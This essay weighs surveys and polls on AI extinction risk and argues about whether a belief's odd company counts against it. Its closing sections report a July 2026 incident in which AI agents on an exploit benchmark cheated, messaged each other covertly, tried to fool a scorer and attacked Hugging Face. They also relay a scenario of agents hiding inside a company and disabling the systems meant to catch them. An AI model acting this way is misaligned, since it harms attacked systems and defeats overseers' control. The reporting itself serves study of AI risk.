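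The expected date moved twelve years closer between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and ChatGPT came out between them. Portfolio reports that the average answer to the extinction question in 2024 was 18.3 per cent, well above the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent at 25 per cent or more. A group of 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential-risk work gave a median of 25 per cent in February 2026 and expected AGI around 2033. The researchers are less worried than the movement and expect a later date, but the two groups' views are closer than the word "fringe" suggests.

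Most of these researchers aren't preparing for the end of the world. Faster AI development would make 34 per cent of them most optimistic, while 34 per cent chose a slower pace and 29 per cent the current one. More of them had substantial or extreme concern about false information such as deepfakes (83 per cent) than about powerful AI with badly set goals (46 per cent). But 72 per cent wanted more research on AI safety.

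The dates are less reliable than they look in the table. When Grace asked respondents when machines would be able to automate every occupation, the even-chance date was 2098, 56 years after the 2042 date for high-level machine intelligence. If a machine can do every task better and more cheaply than a person, it can also do every job made up of those tasks, so the date for occupations shouldn't be later. The 2098 date is as fair a summary of what AI researchers believe as the 2042 date.

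The answers were also 21 months old when they appeared, and the organisers think staff at the leading AI companies are under-represented because those companies now publish less.

### Forecasters and insiders

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. Its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

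These dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. The panel's unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 40 per cent (half of 80), and the unconditional even-chance date is later. Even so, superforecasters, who have no obvious professional stake in AI, gave slightly earlier dates than the experts, which counts against the idea that only enthusiasts expect AGI this century.

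Company leaders expect superintelligent AI much sooner than the average expert does. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei's early 2025 prediction of AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71 per cent of the panel's forecasts, according to Portfolio.

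After Coxon resigned in September 2026, several researchers gave their own estimates of the danger. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, a 2026 paper, reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent without saying by when. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hubinger's estimate is more than 10 per cent within the next decade. Averaging these estimates would be meaningless because they differ in time frame and conditions.

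Others gave no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Bengio told Canada's House of Commons in March that dangerous models able to evade human control were "on the horizon", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

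In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees agreed that AI might eventually improve itself but disagreed about when. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

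### AI as a tool or as an agent

Severin Field, who conducted those interviews, had earlier studied why experts disagree so much about AI risk. LeCun puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 per cent. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, about a sixth worked in industry and about a tenth were AI safety researchers. A Cambridge fellowship for AI safety research paid for the study and supplied most of the safety researchers.

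Field asked respondents how far they agreed with nine statements and found that their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems won't have their own goals, that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves, and that others overstate catastrophic risk. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Even so, 77 per cent of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

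He also asked how well they knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21 per cent knew the term well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it. People who knew it better were less likely to say that catastrophic risk is overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in their answers.

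Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. On this reading, an engineer who has never met the argument that an AI might try to stay switched on has no reason to worry about this happening. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight", which covers ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent thought people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

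But people who are already worried also have more reason to learn the vocabulary. The safety researchers, a tenth of the sample, chose a career in the subject, and they averaged 1.57 out of 5 for agreement that catastrophic risk is overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics. If they also averaged 3.5 out of 4 for knowing the term "instrumental convergence", then with the spread of answers Field reports, the difference between them and everyone else would by itself produce a correlation of around −0.2. Among the academics, there might be no link between knowing the term and fearing AI.

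Field's experiment gives the first reading little support. He had respondents read one of four short texts, including a warning by Russell and a news article that didn't mention extinction, then asked for their opinions again. Their views barely changed, whichever text they read. A short excerpt is a weak test of what years of study might do, and only 87 people got that far, but learning more doesn't seem to change people's minds quickly.

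### Researchers who disagree

LeCun thinks language models, which learn mainly from text, lack the understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan that human-level intelligence requires. He also thinks a machine can be very capable without wanting to dominate, because people would design its objectives. He left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that works on an alternative, so he also has a commercial interest in language models reaching a dead end.

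The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks perform badly in situations unlike their training data, and that more data and computing power won't fix this. Yet in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, because he thinks unreliable systems are dangerous when careless people control them. His example shows that someone can doubt that superintelligence is near and still worry about AI.

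Many researchers share these doubts about scaling. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76 per cent of 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and adds that 77 per cent put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of directly pursuing AGI.

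That survey is evidence only against one route to AGI, since researchers who doubt that route can still expect a new method to succeed. It also predates the latest models, but the doubts have persisted since their release. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, and 52.4 per cent said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 per cent of the same researchers thought AGI already existed. The sample is small, but researchers are too divided for either side to claim a consensus.

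AI ethics scholars object to the emphasis on extinction. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics say that a preoccupation with speculative futures draws attention and regulation away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. This objection is about priorities, so it is compatible with some risk of extinction. Researchers' own priorities give it considerable support.

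In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked 4,260 people who had written AI papers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3 per cent named existential risk. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation each came up about three times as often. Overall, 87 per cent said that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, team member Karanam contrasts these answers with headlines about "doomers".

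The 3 per cent figure is fair evidence against the claim that researchers worry mostly about extinction. It doesn't contradict AI Impacts' findings, because a person can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry most about fraud or propaganda, which are happening now. The figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers, since they put worries about alignment and control (4.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0 per cent), unspecified safety (1.6 per cent) and human disempowerment (1.0 per cent) in separate categories. Adding these to existential risk gives up to about 12 per cent, slightly more than the largest single category, though some answers may be counted twice.

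The London survey is also the best evidence on whether researchers believe AGI is inevitable. The team asked them without defining the term, and 51 per cent agreed, 24 per cent disagreed and 25 per cent chose neither. Those who agreed were more likely than those who disagreed to worry most about existential risk or alignment (5 per cent against 1 per cent), but also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

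The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI will lead to extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that some called the risk low and the evidence very weak, while others said too little was known to estimate it. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the risk at 60–80 per cent.

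### Who answers, and what they are asked

Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited to take its survey in 2024 didn't answer, and those who did may be unusually worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests how much self-selection can matter. Before a Harvard event on existential risk from AI, the audience's median estimate of the risk was about 50 per cent, ten times the median in the 2023 survey of researchers. The wording differed a little, but most of that gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

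AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes precautions against selection bias and evidence that it was limited. In 2023 the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the organisers paid respondents about $50 each. About 95 per cent of people who answered at least one question reached the end, so hardly anyone quit over the questions about extinction. People who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5 per cent median as everybody else, so the most interested people can't have produced that median.

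These are good answers, but they don't settle what the non-respondents think. Even if all of them thought the risk was zero, about 760 published researchers would have put it at 10 per cent or more in 2024. In that worst case they would be a minority of the field, but a very large number of people to attribute to one subculture.

Participation was no better in the London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. They report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which includes people who started but didn't finish. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4 per cent, which is about right if only the analysed answers are counted. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain those researchers are.

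Question wording may be a bigger problem than participation. In one study that AI Impacts discusses, people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, before giving answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that a researcher who meant one in a million would enter 0 or 1 per cent, not 5. That seems right, but it leaves open which way of asking gets people to think harder.

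The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had a similar problem. The institute asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, then presented the average answer, 23 per cent, as the chance of that scenario. It corrected this after criticism, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel.

Definitions can also make a result sound more frightening than it is. NDTV reports that more than 270 experts saw a 10 per cent chance of "catastrophic harm" from AI within five years unless developers add safeguards. The definition covers more than a million deaths or losses of over $100 billion, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses that large. AI Impacts acknowledges a milder version of this problem, since some of its respondents seem to have been thinking of permanent disempowerment rather than extinction.

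### Building and forecasting

People who build AI know a lot about how current systems work, but that doesn't mean they know what will happen in 2042. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts can't have a track record of predicting AGI, so nobody can check how well calibrated they are. The expected date also shifted by twelve years between two surveys, which suggests that the earlier date was based on very little evidence.

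Forecasting specialists agree with AI experts about when advanced AI will arrive, but have rated its danger lower. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 0.38 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the median AI expert. Superforecasters are good at questions that resolve within a year or two, but nobody knows whether that skill carries over to unprecedented events, and AI has changed a great deal since 2022. Still, anyone who cites their early dates in support of the belief also has to take their low estimate of the danger seriously.

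### Where researchers got the idea

The surveys suggest that commercial interest encourages belief in fast AI progress more than fear of AI, although Andreessen accused people who warn about the AI they build of boasting. Company researchers interviewed by Field, Douglas and Krueger were less sceptical of explosive growth than academics were. In the London survey, however, people in firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI.

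Influence from the movement is harder to rule out. Grace has tried putting the logos of MIRI and Bostrom's institute on invitations, and she didn't notice any effect on response rates. The organisers' connections may have shaped the questions, but only 10.3 per cent of respondents in 2023 said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

That low figure is weaker support for the defenders than it appears. People who have barely thought about a subject can't have reached a conclusion through their own research. Their 5 per cent may be a guess, or a polite way of saying that they can't rule out the danger. People who have studied the danger closely have more informed opinions, but most of the literature they read comes from the movement or from people it has funded. It is therefore hard to find a large group of researchers who know the argument well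 and are independent of those who developed it.

Some of the September warnings came from people with ties to MIRI or LessWrong. Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind scientist who told the press that Coxon was right, wrote for LessWrong for years. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes Turner as saying of the danger, "It was literally my day job to think about how to stop that." They know the subject well, but a critic can reasonably decline to count their views as outside confirmation.

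Hinton is a better example of independence. He spent decades on neural networks without publicly worrying about extinction, and changed his mind in 2023. His main reason was technical. Thousands of copies of a digital system can share at once what each has learned, which brains can't do. Bengio also changed his mind after ChatGPT appeared. His nonprofit, LawZero, later took money from Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, but he had begun warning people two years before it opened, so the money can't have caused his change of mind. Both men could easily have found the movement's ideas by then, but they could still assess them with skills learned elsewhere.

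Researchers also influence one another. The three Chalmers professors, for example, may have influenced each other in conversations over lunch. Hinton and Bengio published a joint paper on advanced AI in September 2026 with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others, which counts as one shared judgement rather than a separate one from each signatory. The same caution applies to sceptics, many of whom also know one another and cite the same objections.

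### The public, and the word "fringe"

Most adults have never read any of these people, but in an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53 per cent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) adds that 63 per cent thought people were somewhat or very likely to lose control of AI, and that 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

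Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, the week after Coxon's resignation. Between 55 and 65 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and on average 12 per cent thought it almost certain (IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*). Between 22 and 33 per cent saw little or no risk. The news that week may have raised these numbers, but YouGov had found a majority almost a year earlier. Worry about the pace of AI largely crossed party lines in Europe and Canada, while political differences were clearer in the United States (Dima 2026, *Cursa pentru AI începe să sperie. Se cere o pauză*).

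People are less settled about what to do. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents in each country wanted to pause development and 30 to 40 per cent wanted it to continue. Data for Progress found that 68 per cent of likely American voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. But a CBS News poll from the same month, reported in *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Stopping probably sounds more acceptable when a poll describes a specific bill with safeguards.

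The public also expects less good from AI than experts do. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey found that 56 per cent of AI experts and 17 per cent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) also found practitioners more positive, with favourable views among 33 per cent of them and 10 per cent of the public. This makes a subculture of programmers an unlikely source of the public's pessimism.

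Whether belief in AI risk is "fringe" depends on the belief. Most respondents in these polls think AI might destroy humanity, and about half of AI Impacts' respondents gave extinction or something comparable at least a 10 per cent chance. Only a minority of researchers and the public believe AI will almost certainly kill everyone, though one in eight people hold that view, which is too many to call it fringe. Expecting AI to surpass people at nearly everything within a couple of years is still unusual among the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, but not among the heads of AI companies.

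None of these polls asked about cryonics or other unusual beliefs, but they found so many people who fear AI that only a small share of them could hold a belief that is rare among the public. Even if 1 per cent of American adults favoured cryonics and all of them thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, they would make up less than 2 per cent of the Americans who think AI is likely to do so.

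## What a belief's company says about its truth

Most people who fear AI have never been involved with the rationalist community. But suppose the critics are right that members of the small network at its centre got their belief in AI risk, and several stranger beliefs, from each other. Premise 3 of the clustering argument is that a belief that spreads this way deserves less credence.

Cegłowski supported the premise with a story in his talk on Idle Words. People in robes and beads come to your door and tell you that a UFO will visit Earth in two years, and that humanity must prepare for the "Great Upbeaming". You question them for an hour, they have an answer to everything, and by the end you have never believed anything so strongly. But they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and you judge from all your experience that they are a cult. Cegłowski thought you should trust that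 experience. He had reason to distrust his own judgement. When he lived in Vermont, he used to listen to a radio show about conspiracy theories while driving home at night, and sometimes he pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him.

Hardly anyone would side with the visitors, but only some details of the story justify that. The robes are very weak evidence against them, since judges and monks wear robes too. Speaking in unison matters more, because it suggests that the visitors didn't reach their belief independently. Your own conviction is also poor evidence if an hour with such practised talkers would have convinced you whether or not there was a UFO.

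The story leaves out the sensible next step, which is to ask an astronomer. No astronomer would confirm the visit, and that is a better reason to reject the claim than the robes are. But someone who asks researchers outside the movement about AI risk gets a divided answer, because many take the danger seriously and many don't.

### Convincing arguments for false claims

Scott Alexander described a policy for such situations in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the Slate Star Codex essay that Cegłowski cited. Psychologists use "learned helplessness" for giving up after repeated failure. Alexander had given up on judging arguments about ancient history because crackpots such as Immanuel Velikovsky convinced him as easily as their critics did. He decided to accept what archaeology professors believe and to ignore any argument against it, even one he couldn't answer.

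His reasoning is sound, as an example shows. Suppose a claim has a 20 per cent chance of being true before you hear any argument for it. If you find 90 per cent of arguments convincing, whether the claims they support are true or false, being convinced is no evidence that the claim is true, and your estimate should stay at 20 per cent. If you are a good judge, and still find 90 per cent of the arguments for true claims convincing but only 10 per cent of those for false claims, being convinced should raise your estimate to 69 per cent.

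Alexander applied the policy only to subjects that he knew little about and that were notorious for deceptive arguments. He thought most people should apply it much more widely, and wrote that taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for 99 per cent of people 99 per cent of the time. He suggested that a clever engineer may be easier to recruit for terrorism because he has never been fooled by an argument badly enough to become wary. Doctors, by contrast, have seen so many exciting studies turn out wrong that they wait for many more studies before changing a treatment.

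Alexander mentioned two drawbacks of the policy. It protects a person's existing beliefs, so someone who grew up among astrologers would use it to ignore the case against astrology. And if everybody followed it, nobody would discover when something basic is wrong. He thought that people who never learn this helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only ones who can discover such errors.

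Ancient history is an established field whose experts mostly agree, so Alexander could safely defer to them. A layperson who ignores all arguments about superintelligence has no similar consensus to defer to, and is left with whatever they thought beforehand, which for most people is a guess.

### The genetic fallacy and debunking

Judging a belief by its origin is often called the genetic fallacy. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), an essay on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, credits the term to the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. Its example is an argument against smoking bans on the grounds that the Nazis had one. The argument fails because overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful, and people would have found that evidence even if the Nazi party had never existed.

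In *The Archimedean Urge*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan points out that we believe what we do because of accidents such as where we were born and what education we received, and that this alone doesn't make a belief false or unjustified. But it would be odd if origins never mattered, and critics of the rationalist community rely on the principle that they sometimes do. *The Genetic Fallacy*, an essay on the rationalist site LessWrong, illustrates the same principle with the chess computer Deep Blue. We trust its moves because we know how its program searches for them, although we can't check the moves ourselves.

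A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by exposing its origins. *Debunking Debunking* (Bourget and Mendelovici, 2023) proposes an exact test for when one works. Under this test, a person loses their justification for a belief when they learn that they would be just as likely to have that justification if the belief were false. In the paper's example, Carlos hears that Bob got an A in Alice's class and concludes that Bob is a good student. Then he learns that Alice gives everyone an A. Bob would have got an A even if he were a bad student, so the grade isn't evidence that he is a good one.

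Carlos has lost his reason for thinking that Bob is a good student, but he hasn't learned that Bob is a bad one. If he has also read Bob's excellent essays, he can go on thinking that Bob is a good student. Bourget and Mendelovici make this last point with another example. A random cosmic event makes a child believe that ripe Gala apples are red, so firmly that no later experience can strengthen or weaken the belief. She grows up and sees plenty of red Gala apples. She now has good evidence for her belief, even though a random event caused it.

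Critics of AI risk often want the stronger conclusion that the belief's origins make it probably false. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains why that is much harder to show. A magic eight-ball is a worthless way to answer yes-or-no questions, but it is right about half the time. The process behind a belief counts against it only if that process does worse than chance. Klement calls such a process "anti-reliable" and thinks real examples are rare, though he suggests teenagers determined to disagree with their parents about everything.

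Two people might both give AI catastrophe a 20 per cent chance for different reasons. One started at 5 per cent and moved to 20 because her smartest friends were worried. The other has no such friends and reached 20 by studying how developers train AI systems. Suppose both then learn that the friends would have been worried whether or not there was any danger, because their social circle rewarded worrying. The first person should go back to 5 per cent, but the second has no reason to change their estimate.

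### Two likelihood ratios

How much a belief's company should lower confidence in it depends on a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that company if the belief is true divided by the probability of that company if the belief is false. The starting probability is converted to odds, then multiplied by this ratio to get the updated odds. A 20 per cent probability, for example, is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

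| Chance of such company if the belief is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 0.1875 | About 16% |
| 8% | 80% | 0.1 | 0.025 | About 2.4% |

These numbers are invented, but someone could have real reasons for choosing each row. "Such company" means that a belief's most enthusiastic supporters hold other strange beliefs and that some form cult-like groups.

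A ratio of 0.75 is reasonable for someone who thinks true and false ideas of this kind attract much the same people. The first supporters of any outlandish idea tend to be people who don't mind being thought outlandish. A real threat to humanity would also attract lonely people who want their lives to matter, and would strain their households as much as an imaginary one. The ratio is still below 1 because a true claim should gradually win over people who aren't drawn to strange ideas, while a false one may have to keep relying on those who are.

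To justify 0.1, a critic has to believe that true warnings hardly ever have supporters like these. A historian could test this by listing old warnings about new technologies, recording what sort of people supported each one at the time, and only then looking up which warnings came true. If strange supporters turned out to be ten times as common among the false warnings as among the true ones, 0.1 would be right. None of the critics has offered a count like that.

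Someone could also arrive at 0.1 by mistake. If they gave a mild ratio of 0.75 to each of eight odd things about the rationalist community, such as the interest in cryonics, the polyamory, the group houses and the simulation argument, multiplying the ratios would give about 0.1. But the eight facts aren't independent, as that calculation assumes. If one small network of unconventional people in one part of California explains most of them, each fact after the first adds little, and the eighth adds almost nothing.

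### MIRI's reply

MIRI gave a crankish appearance little weight because it thought that good arguments "screen off" such evidence. One fact screens off another when knowing the first makes the second uninformative. For example, an engineer's reputation is a good guide to whether a bridge will stand, but it adds nothing once you have checked every calculation in the design. In MIRI's own example, two people both look like cranks, but one can't explain why UFOs should land in Greenland within a hundred years, while the other can explain why AGI should arrive in that time. A listener who has heard them both can judge them without going by their looks.

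This is right about a listener who can check the calculations. A listener who would find a bad argument just as convincing can't tell from hearing it whether the engineer is right, so the engineer's reputation matters as much as before. MIRI and Cegłowski were therefore largely giving advice to different people. A machine-learning researcher can follow MIRI's advice, but Cegłowski's better suits most of the audience at a web developers' conference and most members of any parliament, at least on the technical parts.

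MIRI also argued that personal attacks don't distinguish truth from error. You can mock a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 as easily as one who says that 2 + 2 = 5, but you can only prove that the second clown's claim implies 0 = 1. MIRI distrusted the outside view for a similar reason, since people can use it against any correct but unusual idea. Someone who bet against the Wright brothers because so many people had wrongly thought they could fly would have lost their money. If Norman Borlaug, the plant scientist whose high-yielding wheat is often credited with saving a billion lives, had predicted that he would save that many, then on the outside view nobody should have believed him, because almost no one in history could truthfully say the same.

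These examples are misleading because they were chosen after their outcomes were known. Failed inventors and prophets are mostly forgotten, so a list of people whom sceptics wrongly dismissed makes dismissal look like a worse policy than it was. Suppose 1,000 people make astonishing claims and 10 of them are right. If later generations remember all 10 but only 20 of the failures, they will think a third of such people are right, when the true figure is 1 per cent. Somebody who rejected all 1,000 claims would have been right 990 times.

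MIRI's partial answer was that where experiments are easy to run, a method that misses every "first" does little harm, because someone will run the experiment and correct the mistake. The sceptics' opinion didn't stop the Wrights from flying. After an extinction, nobody could correct the mistake. That is a good reason to examine an unlikely warning carefully before rejecting it, but it doesn't make the warning any more likely to be true.

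### Rocketry

The Wrights, who built bicycles, and Borlaug are also an easy test because they kept fairly ordinary company. The pioneers of rocketry are a better test.

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the basic equation of rocket flight in 1903. He also belonged to the Russian cosmist movement, which the "cosmism" in TESCREAL is named after. The movement's founder, Nikolai Fyodorov, wanted science to resurrect everyone who had ever lived, and Tsiolkovsky thought that atoms could feel. Jack Parsons helped found what became the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and developed an important solid rocket fuel in 1942. He also led a lodge of followers of the occultist Aleister Crowley, and in 1946 he performed rituals to bring a goddess to Earth, with the help of L. Ron Hubbard, who later founded Scientology. Hermann Oberth, whose 1923 book inspired a generation of German rocket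 engineers, came to believe that flying saucers were spaceships from another solar system.

Parsons believed in both rocketry and the goddess. Someone who rejected rocketry because he also believed in the goddess would have been right about the goddess but wrong about rocketry. No one could tell which of his ideas would work from knowing what else he believed.

According to the rocket equation, the speed a rocket gains equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its starting mass to its final mass. To gain twice its exhaust speed, a rocket has to start out weighing about 7.4 times what it weighs when the fuel is gone. Any physicist could derive the equation from the conservation of momentum without having heard of Fyodorov. Robert Goddard, an American physics professor, worked out much of the theory on his own and launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in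 1926.

Rocketry is therefore a good example of an argument that could be assessed on its own, so that the strangeness of the people who made it was no longer evidence against it. It also shows that people who judge an argument on its merits can still get it wrong. In 1920 the *New York Times* mocked Goddard for thinking that a rocket could work in a vacuum, where the newspaper believed it would have nothing to push against. The newspaper had checked his argument but got the physics wrong, and it printed a correction in July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon.

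This gives the case for AI risk only limited support. Rocketry is another example that people remember because it worked. Perpetual motion also attracted many ingenious eccentrics, and none of them built a working machine. The case for AI risk contains nothing as easy to check as Tsiolkovsky's equation, and even that equation supported only part of what he believed. It showed that a rocket could leave the Earth, but had no bearing on his hope that humanity would fill the universe. In the same way, the people who expected AI to become very capable very quickly could be right about that and wrong about what happens next.

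### The same test for disbelief

If a belief's origins and the company it keeps matter, they matter for dismissing AI risk too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI. An engineer who enjoys working at an AI company and owns shares in it has a strong motive to conclude that its product is safe. Most people also have a motive to ignore extinction, because thinking about it is unpleasant and ignoring it requires no change of plans. All of these people would probably doubt the danger whether or not it was real, so by Bourget and Mendelovici's test, their doubts alone are not evidence that it isn't.

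Some people who dismiss AI risk are also strange company, including the effective accelerationists, who describe their own movement as a "meta-religion". Someone who discounts AI risk by a ratio of 0.75 because of the rationalists might reasonably discount the opposite view by as much because of the accelerationists. The two corrections would then cancel, returning the probability to 20 per cent.

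Rocketry has an example of motivated disbelief too. The physicist Richard Feynman helped to investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100, while managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000. The managers had promised frequent, routine flights. By the time NASA retired the shuttle it had flown 135 missions and lost two, so the engineers were much closer. (This, too, is a warning that people remember because it came true.)

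A critic can reply that disbelief is the normal starting point and needs no special explanation. Most people who doubt the Great Upbeaming have never studied UFOs, and they are still right. This is a fair point about the starting probability. Someone who thinks 20 per cent is absurdly high for a claim about the end of humanity can start at 1 per cent, and a ratio of 0.75 will then barely matter. But they would be counting the same thing twice if they started low because the claim sounds crazy and then lowered the number again because its believers seem crazy.

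### What people can now observe

Cegłowski criticized the company that believers in AI risk kept, but his stronger complaint was that nobody in 2016 could test the risk by experiment. MIRI agreed that this was "a huge problem". It also listed five propositions and said it would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if it gave up any one of them. People can now partly test one of the five, that a system can become more powerful without becoming more benevolent.

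The best evidence so far comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a place where they could leave each other messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

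Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got the answer, so hundreds began looking for ways to fool the scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some noted that it was unethical. One refused to take part. Among roughly 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one did.

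The incident tests some steps in the case for AI risk much better than others.

| Step | Did the July incident show it? |
|---|---|
| AI systems pursue a goal by means their instructions rule out | Yes |
| They seek access and resources that might help | Yes |
| They work together without permission | Yes, on a large scale |
| They hide what they are doing | From automated checks often, from people rarely |
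| They protect their own existence | Mixed: some risked ending their own runs to help the group |
| They pursue a secret aim for months | No |
| People can't stop them | No: Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July |
| Everyone dies | No, and no safe experiment could show it |

The fifth row fits poorly with a simple version of the theory, which predicts that an agent will try to stay switched on because it can't achieve its goal otherwise. Some of these agents gave up their chance of success so that others could learn something. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to cooperate in certain cases. That may explain this behavior, but the investigation didn't cover it.

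These findings have limits. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the seven questions with the investigators and could redact anything not already public. The investigators say they note every redaction that was important to their conclusions. A commenter on the report's LessWrong page called the terms "extremely restrictive". The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. The investigators warn that the agents made mistakes and could have lied without being caught. The investigators also didn't examine whether the July agents would have been willing to do something much worse.

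The investigators belong to the community that the critics distrust. Cotra, for instance, used to work for Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism that has funded much of the research on AI risk. But even a reader who thinks effective altruism is a cult can accept the basic facts of the attack, because the companies involved published their own accounts. OpenAI wrote a report on the incident, though it had every reason to dispute an embarrassing account, and Hugging Face published a timeline of the break-in.

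Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that, in her personal view, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within six months leading AI agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. The operation could recruit newer models and disable the systems meant to catch it, until it controlled the company. By then governments and armies might depend on that company's AI.

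None of those steps has happened, and "50% of the way" isn't a measurement, because nobody knows the total distance. One commenter asked what the mechanism would be and doubted that most of the candidates could be ready in six months. Another wondered whether "rogue agency" was the right description, since the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete their task. In Cotra's favour, she lists five things she got wrong before she saw the data, such as assuming that the agents wanted to steal answers. The evidence did change her mind, although this would support her method more strongly if she also reported a case in which evidence had made her less worried.

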